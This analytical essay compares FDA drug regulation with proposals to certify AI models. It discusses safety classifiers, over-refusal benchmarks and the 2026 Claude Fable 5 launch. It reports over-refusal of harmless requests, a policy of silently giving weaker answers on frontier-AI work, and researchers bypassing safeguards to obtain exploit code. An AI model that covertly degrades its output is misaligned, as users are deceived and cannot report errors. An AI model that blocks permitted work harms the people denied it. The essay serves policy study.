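The West German company Chemie Grünenthal began selling thalidomide as a sedative in 1957, and pregnant women in many countries took it for nausea. The drug damaged embryos, leaving about 10,000 babies with missing or shortened limbs and other severe injuries. Many of them died.

The American company Richardson-Merrell applied to sell thalidomide in September 1960. A 1938 law required companies to show that a drug was safe, but not that it worked, and let them start selling it after 60 days unless the FDA objected. Frances Kelsey, the FDA medical officer in charge, thought the safety data were inadequate. She kept declaring the application incomplete, which restarted the 60 days each time, until news arrived from Europe linking the drug to birth defects. Thalidomide never went on sale in the United States, but the company had given samples to more than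 1,000 doctors, and the FDA later identified 17 affected babies.

In October 1962 Congress passed the Kefauver-Harris Amendments, which require "substantial evidence" from well-controlled studies that a drug works. They also abolished the automatic approval that Kelsey had spent more than a year fending off. The American AI Security Act would give AI developers a similar automatic approval.

Thalidomide is good evidence for reviewing products before release. It's weaker evidence for requiring proof of effectiveness, the main new requirement in the 1962 law, because Kelsey stopped the drug on safety grounds under the old law, and the drug did work as a sedative.

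### Blame for a harmful approval and for a delay

When a drug injures people, the victims can be identified, and so can the official who approved it. When the FDA delays a drug that would have saved people, they die of their disease, and their families usually never learn that a treatment existed. An official who wants to avoid trouble therefore has a reason to be stricter than patients would like. Frances Kelsey, an FDA reviewer, received a medal from President Kennedy for holding back thalidomide. Alexander Schmidt, then the FDA's commissioner, complained in 1974 that he could find no congressional investigation into a failure to approve a drug, but that hearings criticising approvals were too many to count.

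The FDA's bias towards refusal is strongest where patients have not organised. Patients who know what they are missing can press the agency to approve drugs. In October 1988 about a thousand AIDS activists protested outside its headquarters to demand faster access to experimental drugs, and it later created quicker routes for drugs that treat serious diseases. Daniel Carpenter, the political scientist who later co-wrote *An FDA for AI?*, found in 2002 that the FDA approved drugs faster when the disease had wealthier patient organisations and more press coverage. In 2021 the FDA approved aducanumab for Alzheimer's disease against the advice of almost all its outside experts.

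### What caution cost

The economist Sam Peltzman tried to measure the harm done by the 1962 law in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973). American companies had introduced about 40 new drugs a year in the decade before the law, and about 16 a year in the rest of the 1960s. Peltzman's model, fitted to the earlier years, did not predict this fall, so he attributed all of it to the law. He also looked for a benefit in the sales figures. If useless drugs had been common before 1962, doctors should have often tried new drugs, been disappointed and prescribed them less, and this should have happened less often after the law. He found little sign of such a change, and concluded that patients had lost far more from the reduced supply of new drugs than they had saved by not buying useless ones.

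McGuire, Nelson and Spavins disputed his statistical method in the same journal two years later. The number of new drugs had also begun to fall before 1962, and it fell in other countries too. Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas (1978) compared the United States with Britain and found that new drugs per dollar of research fell about sixfold in the United States during the 1960s and about threefold in Britain. American regulation could therefore account for roughly a halving, but that estimate is uncertain because Britain was also tightening its rules.

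Peltzman's use of sales to judge drug quality looks even less reliable. After 1962, the FDA had outside panels review the drugs it had approved since 1938, and it eventually classed about 1,050 of some 3,400 products as ineffective, though doctors had been prescribing them for years.

William Wardell, a clinical pharmacologist, compared when new drugs reached patients in Britain and the United States. He found that between 1962 and 1971, about four times as many were available only in Britain as only in the United States, a gap that became known as the drug lag. He estimated that one of the missing drugs, the beta-blocker practolol, could save 10,000 American lives a year. But practolol damaged some patients' eyes and abdominal linings, and its maker withdrew the tablets in the mid-1970s. Other beta-blockers do prevent deaths after heart attacks, so the FDA's delay in approving beta-blockers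 probably killed many people, though it also spared some Americans serious injury from practolol.

### User fees, deadlines and Vioxx

A 1992 law let the FDA charge drug companies fees and use the money to hire more reviewers. In return, the agency accepted review deadlines, which later settled at ten months for most drugs and six for urgent ones. The median approval time for standard drugs fell from 27 months in 1993 to 14 months in 2001, according to a 2002 report by the General Accounting Office, Congress's audit agency. The share of new drugs that companies later withdrew for safety reasons was 3.1% in the eight years before the fees and 3.5% in the eight years after.

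Philipson and colleagues (2008) estimated that the faster approvals were worth between 140,000 and 310,000 years of life. Their extreme upper limit on the harm was 56,000 years of life lost to drugs that companies later withdrew. They converted the benefit from money into years of life, so that estimate is less certain than it looks, but on this evidence the extra reviewers did much more good than harm.

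The deadlines themselves may have done some damage. Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn (2008) found that drugs the FDA approved just before a deadline later had more safety problems, such as withdrawals and severe new warnings, than drugs it approved at other times. FDA staff disputed the data, but the researchers still found the pattern after making corrections. Haste is the obvious explanation, though difficult cases might also tend to take until the deadline. An AI certifier with a 30-day limit and too few testers would have more reason to worry than the FDA, which got extra staff along with its deadlines.

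The best-known drug failure of the period is Vioxx, a painkiller from Merck that the FDA approved in May 1999 after a six-month review. In a trial published the next year, arthritis patients on Vioxx had several times as many heart attacks as patients on an older painkiller, naproxen. Merck argued that naproxen was protecting the heart, but it withdrew Vioxx in September 2004 after a trial against a placebo found about twice the risk of heart attacks and strokes. David Graham, an FDA safety officer, and his colleagues estimated that Vioxx had caused between 88,000 and 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States.

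A slower review of Vioxx in 1999 might not have prevented the harm. In the placebo trial, the difference in cardiovascular risk appeared only after about 18 months of use, longer than most patients had taken the drug before approval. The more avoidable failure came after 2000, when the FDA had a warning but no power to order the trial that would have settled the question. Congress granted that power in 2007.

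### An error cap for each disease

Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019), in *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?*, estimated which limit on the chance of approving an ineffective drug would do patients the least overall harm. For pancreatic cancer, which is usually fatal, the limit was between 23.9% and 27.8%, about ten times the customary 2.5%. For prostate cancer, which is less deadly, it was between 1.2% and 1.5%. By this standard, the FDA is much too strict with pancreatic cancer drugs and somewhat too lax with prostate cancer drugs.

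In *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?*, the working paper behind the article, Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015) score the severity of each disease from 0 to 1. They add deaths to years lived with disability, weighted by how bad the disability is, and divide by the number of people who have the disease or died of it. Pancreatic cancer scores 0.71. The same formula applied to injuries from medical treatment gives 0.07, which they use as the harm from taking a useless drug with side effects. Refusing a useful drug for pancreatic cancer is therefore about ten times as bad, per patient, as approving a useless one. They also count harm during the trial, because some participants take a useless drug and larger trials make everyone else wait longer for a useful one.

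If a drug is as likely to work as not, the best cutoff for a trial's result is

cutoff = d/2 − ln(R)/d

Here R is the ratio of the two harms, about 10 for pancreatic cancer. The distance, in standard deviations, between the average result of a useless drug and that of a useful one is d, which increases with the size of the trial. If the two errors are equally bad, ln(R) is zero and the cutoff is halfway between the two averages. For pancreatic cancer, the best trial has 1,027 patients in each group, which makes d about 2.8 and the cutoff about 0.6. A useless drug would exceed that cutoff by luck a little more than a quarter of the time.

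The working paper covers 25 diseases, including these:

| Disease | Severity | Patients in each group | Best cap on approving a useless drug |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pancreatic cancer | 0.71 | 1,027 | 27.9% |
| Cirrhosis of the liver | 0.49 | 1,300 | 16.6% |
| Hypertensive heart disease | 0.27 | 1,633 | 8.1% |
| Ischemic heart disease | 0.12 | 2,028 | 3.3% |
| Prostate cancer | 0.05 | 2,414 | 1.2% |

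The recommended trials would detect more than 98% of useful drugs for every disease but one, compared with the usual 80% or 90%. For prostate cancer, the method leads to both a stricter cap on false positives and a larger trial.

The numbers depend heavily on the assumptions. If 60% of pancreatic cancer drugs worked instead of 50%, the best cap would rise from 27.9% to 51.2%, partly because the best trial would also be smaller. Montazerhodjat and Lo treat side effects as equally bad for every disease. They also count the full burden of the disease as the loss from refusing a useful drug, as if the drug would cure everyone, though many cancer drugs add only a few months of life. This raises the best cap most for the deadliest diseases. The score of 0.05 for prostate cancer is an average, and a man with advanced prostate cancer is in far greater danger than it implies.

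The assumption that 50% of candidates work might not hold under the policy, because companies would have less reason to drop weak candidates early if they knew that a useless drug had more than a one-in-four chance of approval. If only 10 of 100 candidates worked, a cap of 27.9% would let through about 25 useless drugs along with the 10 useful ones. The AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024), a study by a research group critical of the AI industry, cites the legal scholar Amy Kapczynski's related point that people didn't know much about how drugs worked until an agency gave companies a motive to find out.

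I trust the direction of the result more than its size. In its January 2026 guidance on Bayesian trials, which can take earlier evidence into account, the FDA still proposed first that they be calibrated to the usual Type I (false positive) error rate, as the blog post *FDA guidance on Bayesian clinical trials* (2026) notes with some dismay.

### Proposals for an FDA for AI

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the AI industry, asked Congress in 2023 for an FDA-like regime that would balance a model's risks and benefits. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, then examined in *Safe before sale* (2023) how FDA-style oversight could work for foundation models.

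The idea returned in autumn 2026, when Hinton said on a podcast that convincing the FDA takes "about $1 billion worth of work" and that a similar process was the least society should have for AI, according to Entrepreneur's *He Helped Create Modern AI*. The drug-style authority he proposed in November would require "very good statistical evidence" that a model does more good than harm, he told The Guardian. Tom's Guide's *'We would have been better off never developing it'* quotes him comparing the industry's preferred approach, release first and lawsuits later, to the handling of thalidomide. The thalidomide comparison supports a safety review before release, but proving that a model does more good than harm is a much heavier requirement, closer to the one Congress added for drugs in 1962.

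An opinion piece in the Observer that autumn argued that laboratories could keep developing at full speed if their models were tested before release, as drugs are. Carpenter and Ezell see a difficulty, because thieves can steal an unreleased model, whereas a failed drug harms nobody on the shelf. A regulator might therefore also have to approve large training runs.

Opponents stress delay. *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe*, a newsletter essay, argues that delaying a frontier model could do more harm than delaying a treatment, because it could slow progress across the whole economy. That is possible, but people would still have the previous model, so they would lose only the new model's improvements over it. A patient waiting for the first effective treatment has no effective alternative. The essay's other complaint, that large companies can afford the process and startups can't,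 is harder to dismiss if approval really costs a billion dollars.

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, joined the critics of Executive Order 14409 in July 2026, arguing that the order might have created an FDA for AI in practice. The FDA's process is clearer than the order's, because a drug company knows years in advance what its trial has to show.

Carpenter and Ezell list what makes drug approval workable: an identifiable product, identifiable companies, tests that measure known risks, and a regulator who can see those tests and detect unapproved products. They take no position on whether its benefits outweigh its drawbacks. They think the two main obstacles for AI are enforcing the rules and the lack of large samples and well-defined risks, but they don't consider these permanent. When American drug law began in 1906, regulators could act only after a drug was on sale, and the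 law took decades to reach its present form. The AI Now Institute likewise draws lessons from the FDA without treating it as a road map. One lesson is that a company that can't sell without approval has to take the regulator seriously, whereas fines are often just a budget item for a rich technology company.

### One use or countless uses

The FDA approves a drug for particular patients at a particular dose. Doctors may prescribe it for other purposes, and Radley and colleagues (2006) estimated that they did so in about a fifth of prescriptions for common drugs. But a doctor still has to decide whether the drug suits the patient, and nobody makes that judgment when a person opens a chatbot.

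Libnanews observes that a favourable assessment of a general model covers only the uses that somebody examined. A certifier could approve a model for one product, such as a tool that writes up hospital notes, but most people use general assistants, which would need thousands of such approvals. AI certifiers have mostly tested for a few forbidden uses instead. That is practical, but a pass then means only that the testers didn't find those particular dangers, which is a much narrower finding than a drug approval.

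### Benefits that nobody measures

Chemotherapy is toxic, but the FDA approves it because trials show that patients live longer with it. AI certifiers mostly lack equivalent evidence. AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA Model*, a chapter of the same study, argues that AI policy has concentrated on risk and neglected whether the systems work. A certifier that tests only for danger can't tell how much people lose when it holds a model back, and it needs to know that as well as the danger to set a cutoff.

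Some benefits are measurable. Researchers could randomly give a model to half of a group of security teams and count how many flaws each half repairs, much as Hong and colleagues did with novices in a laboratory. Such a trial would be most useful for dual-use abilities. It wouldn't measure the total benefit of a general model, so it wouldn't be enough to meet Hinton's standard.

Harm is no easier to estimate. If 3,000 patients take a drug and none suffers a particular injury, the true rate is probably below 1 in 1,000. Testers can count how often an AI model gives dangerous help, but they can't observe a few thousand releases of it and count how many lead to an epidemic. Carpenter and Ezell add that tests tend to cover harms people have already imagined, just as bank stress tests before 2008 didn't include a severe enough fall in house prices.

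### Harm to people who never used the product

A dying patient can reasonably accept a weaker test because the patient both bears the risk and stands to gain, so it makes sense for Isakov and colleagues to vary the cap with the severity of the disease. When someone misuses an AI model, the victims are mostly other people, who didn't agree to the risk and may have gained nothing from the model. A company's customers can't consent for them, however much they want the model.

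Opioid painkillers are a closer comparison to AI models than cancer drugs are, because some of the pills reach people without a prescription. In 2017 the US National Academies recommended that the FDA also consider those people when it makes decisions about opioids. An AI certifier would have to consider people other than the intended users for every model with dangerous abilities.

Officials deciding whether to certify AI models would probably feel the same pressure to refuse as the FDA's reviewers. The pressure should be weaker when a model is already in use and its users can protest, as saccharin's users did in 1977.

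### A product that changes after approval

A molecule stays the same after approval, but an AI model can become more or less dangerous when developers retrain it or when users connect it to new tools or build software around it. Carpenter and Ezell see this as a problem of definition, because a regulator has to decide when a modified model counts as a new one. Reviewing every change would delay harmless updates, but if nobody reviews any, the certificate may soon be out of date. Congress chose a middle course in 2022 for medical devices that contain AI. A manufacturer can submit a plan for future changes and, if the FDA approves it, make those changes without applying again, though this only works for ones that somebody foresaw.

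Later monitoring could catch some of the rest, but the FDA's record on it is poor. Companies promised 85 follow-up studies for drugs the FDA approved in 2008. Five years later, they had fulfilled 26 of those commitments, according to figures that Carpenter and Ezell cite.

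## Safeguards as a condition of release, and the harmless requests they block

In 1998 the FDA approved thalidomide after all, for a painful complication of leprosy. Doctors and pharmacies had to register before handling it, and women of childbearing age had to use contraception and take regular pregnancy tests. Similarly, when a model crosses a capability threshold, AI developers usually release it with safeguards instead of holding it back.

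Requiring safeguards as a condition of release shifts false positives from models to individual requests. The public gets the model, but some people who ask it harmless questions get a refusal or an answer from a weaker model. The certifier then has to judge the safeguards as well as the model, and safeguards can fail by blocking too much or too little.

### How developers train a safety classifier

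Developers train the model to decline dangerous requests, search past usage for signs of misuse, and run safety classifiers that check requests and answers in real time. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes a way to build these classifiers from a "constitution", a set of plain-language rules about which content to allow and which to block. A language model writes many examples of allowed and blocked content, and researchers train the classifier on them. To change what the classifier blocks, they rewrite the rules, generate new examples and retrain it.

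When training a classifier, examples of allowed content matter as much as examples of forbidden content. Suppose a rule forbids instructions for making nerve agents. If the training examples include no harmless questions about how hospitals treat nerve-agent poisoning, the classifier may learn to block any mention of nerve agents.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its models Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 describes a cybersecurity classifier with two stages. The first stage is a probe, a small program that screens all traffic by reading the numbers the main model computes internally. The probe sends anything suspicious to the second stage, a separate language model, and the decision to block depends on both results. Anthropic trained this system on harmful exchanges, on versions of them disguised the way an attacker might, and on attacks from automated testers. It gave extra weight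 to long tasks that a model carries out on its own, because those make widespread abuse possible.

The developer also has to choose a cutoff for blocking requests, and may deliberately set it low. Anthropic explains in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it sets its classifiers to block some requests it knows are probably harmless, which it calls a safety margin. A request has to look clearly safe to get through, so fewer harmful ones do. The margin also limits the damage from a weak jailbreak (a prompt that gets round the safeguards), because someone who gets only slightly past the cutoff reaches material that was harmless anyway.

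### What happens to a blocked request

Under fallback, a less capable model answers a flagged request, so the user gets a reply instead of a refusal. According to Anthropic's help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, the user sees a notice and a label naming the model that replied. The conversation stays on the weaker model until the user switches back, and it may fall back again if it still contains the original request. Users can turn off automatic switching, in which case a flagged request pauses the conversation. Outside developers who build on the model get no fallback unless they set it up, so a false positive may stop their product from working.

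Falling back to a weaker model makes a false positive less harmful, because the user loses only the difference between the two models. That difference may be nothing for a question about a blood test, but it may be most of the value for someone who pays more for the stronger model because the weaker one can't do the job. Under the expected-cost rule, less harmful false positives justify a lower cutoff, which produces more of them.

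The checks cover everything the model reads, including files, search results and its memory of earlier conversations, so text that a user didn't type can trigger a block. Anthropic also charges for requests that it blocks before any answer appears, if the reason was biology, frontier AI development or an attempt to copy the model's abilities. It does this to make coordinated attacks on the safeguards more expensive. It chose these categories because they had its lowest false positive rates in September 2026, but it doesn't give the rates.

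### A thousand harmless requests for each harmful one

Suppose that one request in 100,000 is harmful, and that a classifier blocks 99% of harmful requests and 1% of harmless ones. Out of 100,000 requests, it will block about 1,000 harmless ones and almost certainly the harmful one. Only about one in 1,000 blocked requests is then harmful, even though the classifier is right 99% of the time.

Raising the catch rate from 99% to 100% would barely change this ratio, but lowering the false positive rate to 0.05% would cut it to about 50 harmless requests blocked for each harmful one. To reach one for one, the classifier would have to flag only 0.001% of harmless requests. The ratio depends just as much on the base rate. If one request in a million is harmful, the original classifier blocks about 10,000 harmless requests for each harmful one. Developers don't publish this base rate, and they may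 not know it, because many harmful requests look ordinary.

Blocking a thousand harmless requests to stop one harmful one can still be worth it. If each harmless user loses a minute to a weaker answer, the total is about 17 hours, a small loss compared with an epidemic. But one harmful request rarely determines whether an attack happens, and many would-be attackers would fail even with the model's help. The same ratio is much harder to justify for requests whose worst outcome is a defaced website.

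Long tasks make small error rates matter more. A model that writes software on its own may take a hundred steps, and the classifier checks each one. If it wrongly flags 1% of harmless steps, and its errors are independent, only about 37% of such tasks finish without an interruption. At an error rate of 0.05%, about 95% do. Attackers also need many steps, so the classifier is likely to flag them too, unless they find a disguise that works every time.

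### Published error rates

Anthropic has published several figures for its own classifiers.

| Classifier | Measured on | Blocking | Resistance to attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| First version, January 2025 | 5,000 conversations | Refusals up by 0.38 percentage points | Successful jailbreaks down from 86% to 4.4% in an automated test |
| Second version, January 2026 | One month of traffic | 0.05% of requests refused | One serious weakness found in about 198,000 attempts |
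| Fable 5, all new classifiers, June 2026 | Early sessions | Fallback in under 5% of sessions | No jailbreak found that worked broadly |
| Fable 5, AI development only, June 2026 | Company estimate | About 0.03% of traffic affected | Not published |

The first figure is rough, because 0.38% of 5,000 conversations is only 19. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) reports the second, which comes from running the system on real requests to Claude Sonnet 4.5 throughout December 2025 without letting it block anything. The first stage passed about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, which cleared about 99% of it. Because the second stage, which needs more computation, handled so little traffic, the system increased total computation by 3.5%, compared with 23.7% for the 2025 system.

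A refusal rate includes some correct refusals, so it differs from the false positive rate, but the difference is small if harmful requests are rare. If one request in 100,000 is harmful, at least 49 of the 50 requests that the second system refuses are harmless.

The rates in the table aren't directly comparable, so they don't show that Fable 5's classifiers were a hundred times less accurate than the one from January. The earlier systems covered a narrow set of weapons questions, whereas Fable 5's covered most of biology and much of cybersecurity. The units also differ. A session contains many requests, and if a typical one had 20, a fallback in 5% of sessions would mean flagging only about 0.26% of requests. Only Anthropic has the traffic data, so outsiders can't check any of these figures.

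### Tests of over-refusal

Researchers outside the companies measure over-refusal differently, by writing harmless prompts that sound dangerous and counting how many a model refuses. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives the example "How to kill a python process", a routine question about stopping a computer program.

XSTest, one of the standard tests, has 250 safe prompts and 200 unsafe ones that resemble them. Like China's filing test, it penalises both refusing safe prompts and answering unsafe ones. *Light Alignment Improves LLM Safety via Model Self-Reflection with a Single Neuron* (2026) combines the two kinds of error into one rate, weighted by the number of prompts of each kind. A model that refuses everything gets 55.6% wrong, and one that answers everything gets 44.4% wrong. This weighting assumes that almost half of all requests are harmful, so a developer who used the score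 to choose a cutoff would be optimising for a higher share of harmful requests than any developer receives.

Newer tests cover more of the ways a model can misread a harmless request. *Beyond Over-Refusal* (2025) introduces a test with 340 safe prompts of 12 types, including figurative language such as a question about how to "destroy my inbox". A companion test uses whole conversations, because a model may follow several instructions in a language lesson and then refuse the next one even though it is harmless.

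The results depend on what counts as a refusal. *UpSafe°C* (2025) compares training methods on the hardest prompts in a test called OR-Bench, all of which are harmless. Ordinary safety training raised full refusals from 26.2% to 39.9%. The paper's method raised them only to 30.1%, but it partially refused another 9.7% of prompts. If partial refusals count, the two methods are almost equal, at 40.9% for ordinary training and 39.8% for the paper's method. The FalseReject test counts a safe partial answer as a success, while the XSTest score above counts a partial refusal as an error. Neither choice is clearly wrong, because a partial answer may be all the user needed.

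*The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) reports OR-Bench results for 21 models. The models refused between 0.26% and 40.7% of harmless prompts, and these rates had almost no correlation (−0.03) with how often the models complied with harmful ones. The model that refused most, Airavata, still complied with 11.7% of the harmful prompts. Many of the wrongly refused prompts were about persuasion, political disagreement or other sensitive subjects. One model declined to build a website because its content would be "debatable".

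So a high refusal rate is poor evidence that a model is safe. Still, if a developer moves a given model's cutoff so that it refuses fewer harmless requests, the model will also answer more harmful ones.

These percentages are also a poor guide to daily use, because few real requests sound as alarming as the test prompts. A test of the model alone can also miss the effect of the safeguards around it. Anthropic reported very low over-refusal for Fable 5 on subjects such as user wellbeing and political bias, but users complained about blocked requests from the first day. Those blocks came from the separate classifiers.

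### The launch of Claude Fable 5

In April 2026 Anthropic gave its first "Mythos-class" model, which was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, only to a small group of organisations that defend important software. On 9 June it released a model of this class to the public, as Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported that day. The public version, Claude Fable 5, had additional classifiers. Approved partners received the same model under the name Claude Mythos 5, with its cybersecurity safeguards lifted.

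Neither of Anthropic's upper thresholds required the classifiers. The company placed the model in the lower of its two tiers for cyberattacks and below CB-2, its threshold for novel weapons. But it was much less sure of the CB-2 judgement than it had been with earlier models, and thought the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers if it had no safeguards, so it used the classifiers as a precaution in case it was wrong.

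Anthropic set a wider safety margin for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch. It routed requests about cybersecurity, and almost all requests about biology, to the older Claude Opus 4.8. Waiting for more precise biology classifiers would have delayed the public release by weeks or months, according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). The company expected many false positives and said so in advance.

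The newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz defends this choice in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. He thinks the practical alternative to Fable falling back to Opus about 5% of the time was Opus all the time, not the 1% fallback rate that users might imagine. He is right that fallback leaves most people no worse off than before the launch, but someone working in biology gained very little, since nearly all of their requests went to Opus.

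Complaints about the safeguards came quickly. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher who had joined Anthropic the month before, praised the model but called its safeguards "a little too trigger-happy". Noqta, a Tunisian technology site, reports that a researcher triggered a fallback by typing only "Hello", and an immunologist by using the word "cancer". These stories are hard to verify, and Noqta describes the fallbacks as silent, whereas Anthropic had promised a notice. The first story could still be true. If the classifier also read the researcher's stored files or earlier conversations, something in them, rather than the greeting, may have triggered the fallback.

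### Safeguards that users couldn't see

The angriest complaints were about a paragraph in the 319-page system card. When Fable 5 detected work on frontier AI development, such as building the infrastructure to train large models, it would deliberately give a weaker answer without telling the user. Anthropic added this restriction because other developers might use Fable 5 to build equally dangerous models without comparable protections. It estimated that the restriction would affect about 0.03% of traffic.

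Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called the practice "appalling". Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on technology, called it "secret sabotage" and thought it strengthened the suspicion that AI companies use safety to protect a monopoly. Behnam Neyshabur, who had co-led Anthropic's effort to build an AI scientist, said the limits would hurt people using AI to study cancer and Alzheimer's disease. Anthropic said its classifiers targeted a narrow set of tasks and shouldn't affect most AI research.

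Within two days of the launch, Anthropic apologised and promised that flagged requests would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8. The programmer Simon Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, quotes the company as saying that a visible safeguard has to be robust because users can probe it, while a hidden one can be narrower and cause very few false positives. Anthropic now said it had made the wrong trade-off.

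The technical argument is plausible. If attackers can't tell when they have triggered a safeguard, they can't easily find its limits, and the developer needs a smaller margin. But a hidden false positive does more harm than a visible one. A researcher who gets a weakened answer may build on it, or publish a comparison in which Fable 5 looks worse than it is. Users also can't report a mistake they don't know about, so the company would have had little chance of finding out whether there really were "very few" false positives. Willison welcomed the change but wanted Anthropic to drop the restriction altogether.

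### The directive of 12 June

Anthropic received an export-control directive at 5:21 p.m. Washington time on Friday 12 June, three days after the launch. It barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's foreign employees, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5 inside or outside the United States. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the directive, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

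Nationality mattered because of the "deemed export" rule. The law firm Steptoe explains that giving a foreigner access to controlled technology inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's country. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes the case as the first known US use of export controls on a particular frontier model for national security reasons.

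The government acted after learning that researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards, and that the model had then identified several software flaws and written code to exploit one. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised the matter with senior officials, according to an Axios report that Steptoe cites. Senator Mark Kelly, a Democrat, agreed with the administration and called the models' reach into federal and financial systems "very concerning".

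Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), issued the same day, objected that the letter gave no specific details of the concern and that the company had received only verbal evidence. It said that government bodies, outside firms and Anthropic's own staff had tested the safeguards for thousands of hours, and that nobody had found a universal jailbreak, one that works across a wide range of harmful requests. It added that every safeguard in the industry was vulnerable to narrower jailbreaks.

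Anthropic then tested weaker models. Many of them could find the flaws described in the Amazon report, and all eight that it tried could produce the exploit code. The eight included Anthropic's own small Claude Haiku 4.5, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Anthropic concluded that the bypass had allowed only routine defensive work, which the classifier had been blocking as part of its safety margin.

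Many security experts also opposed the order. A group led by Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, wrote that the government had taken the best models away from defenders without a real risk to justify it.

### The suspension as a certifier's decision

Whether the suspension was a false positive depends first on which models the suspended one is compared with. If Anthropic's tests are right, the bypass gave people no ability they couldn't get from weaker models, including a Chinese one. In that case, the government took a model off the market for something harmless by the standard of uplift. But Anthropic wanted its model back on the market, and no independent test of these findings is public.

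Officials may have feared what the bypass could lead to rather than what it had produced. The model behind the classifiers wrote a working exploit in 88% of attempts in one of Anthropic's tests on the Firefox browser, compared with 9% for Opus 4.8. When officials hear that someone has bypassed the safeguards, they can't immediately tell how much further the same method might go. Fable 5 ran on Anthropic's servers, so the government could stop access and restore it later. Together, these points are a fair argument for a short pause while experts examine the evidence.

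The bypass of Fable 5's safeguards is a weaker argument for an order this broad. The partners using Mythos 5 already had its cybersecurity safeguards lifted, so the bypass gave them nothing new. The order also sorted users by nationality, although an American criminal could have used the bypass just as well as a foreign one. Anthropic could perhaps have blocked nearly all cybersecurity requests for a few weeks, much as it was already doing with biology. That would have contained the feared danger and left the model available for other uses.

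The government never published the letter, the Amazon report or the standard it applied. Anthropic argued that a general standard of recalling models over one narrow jailbreak would stop nearly all new releases. That follows if the government's standard was "any narrow jailbreak", but nobody outside the government knows what it was, so the next developer can't tell which finding would take its model offline. Anthropic didn't dispute that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but it wanted a process set out in law and based on technical grounds.

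### The return on 1 July

The Commerce Department let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on 30 June. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that officials had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5", according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. That is the work of a certifier, although no law required his approval for a release. Sobhan (2026) reported in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that OpenAI's gated rollout of GPT-5.6, at about the same time, also followed a government request.

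CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, had examined both the old safeguards and the new ones. Anthropic says CAISI's researchers agree that the safeguards are "extraordinarily strong", which implies that they thought so of the old ones too. If they did, the suspension is harder to explain. CAISI's own findings aren't public, so it isn't clear what it tested or whether it had reservations.

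Fable 5 came back on 1 July with a new classifier, which Anthropic says blocks the technique in the Amazon report in over 99% of cases. CyberScoop, a cybersecurity news site, gives the figure as 99.9%. Anthropic also says the technique led only to routine defensive work, so the figure measures how reliably the classifier blocks something the company considers harmless, not the share of dangerous requests it catches.

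Anthropic acknowledged that the new classifier flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging, and CyberScoop expected it to make Fable 5 even harder to use for defensive security. The government had withdrawn one model from everybody, which may have been a false positive, and it ended that withdrawal in return for many smaller false positives.

Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft and Google have since begun drafting a common scale for rating jailbreaks. The scale would measure how much more a jailbreak lets an attacker do than existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work it takes to use and how easily others could find it. By Anthropic's account, the Amazon finding would score low on the first two. The scale could prevent another suspension over a minor finding, provided someone other than the developer assigns the scores.

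### The August revision and Fable 5.1

On 7 August Anthropic announced that it had reduced biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in its own tests. Its staff had rewritten the classifier's constitution to describe harmless uses in detail, asked experts inside and outside the company for comments, and retrained the classifier on new examples. Users could now ask Fable 5 about lab results, symptoms and school biology with far fewer interruptions, and doctors could get more help with clinical work.

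Professional biologists gained much less. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to a weaker model, by then Opus 5. Such questions are hard to sort. Anthropic points out that making a live vaccine requires growing the pathogen it protects against, and that the blood-pressure drug captopril came from research on toxic parts of snake venom. Better analysis of the same text can't always distinguish such work from an attacker's, so Anthropic has turned to verifying who the user is.

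Its successor, Fable 5.1, came out in September. Anthropic reports that it causes fewer false positives than Fable 5 did at launch, though its safeguards are still more likely to trigger than Opus 5's. Fable 5.1 also lets every user look for vulnerabilities in source code. Three months earlier, the government had taken Fable 5 offline after a report that it could be made to identify software flaws. The two decisions don't completely contradict each other, because writing attack code is still prohibited, but much of what the old classifier blocked in this area is now acceptable use.

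### What a fall in fallbacks can't show

A developer can reduce fallbacks by building a classifier that separates harmless from harmful requests more accurately, or by raising the cutoff on the existing one. The number of fallbacks may fall by the same amount either way.

Suppose a classifier's scores follow the bell curves from the earlier example, with harmless requests centred on 0 and harmful ones on 2. With the cutoff at 0, the classifier flags 50% of harmless requests and catches about 98% of harmful ones. The developer wants 85% fewer fallbacks, which means reducing the share of harmless requests flagged to only 7.5%.

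| Change | Harmless requests flagged | Harmful requests caught |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 98% |
| Same classifier, higher cutoff | 7.5% | 71% |
| Better classifier, centres 4 apart | 7.5% | 99.5% |

A user would notice no difference between the classifiers in the second and third rows, but an attacker would, because the second misses more than a quarter of harmful requests and the third misses one in 200. Fallbacks can also become less common because the developer redefines some content as acceptable or, in live traffic, because frustrated biologists have stopped sending requests.

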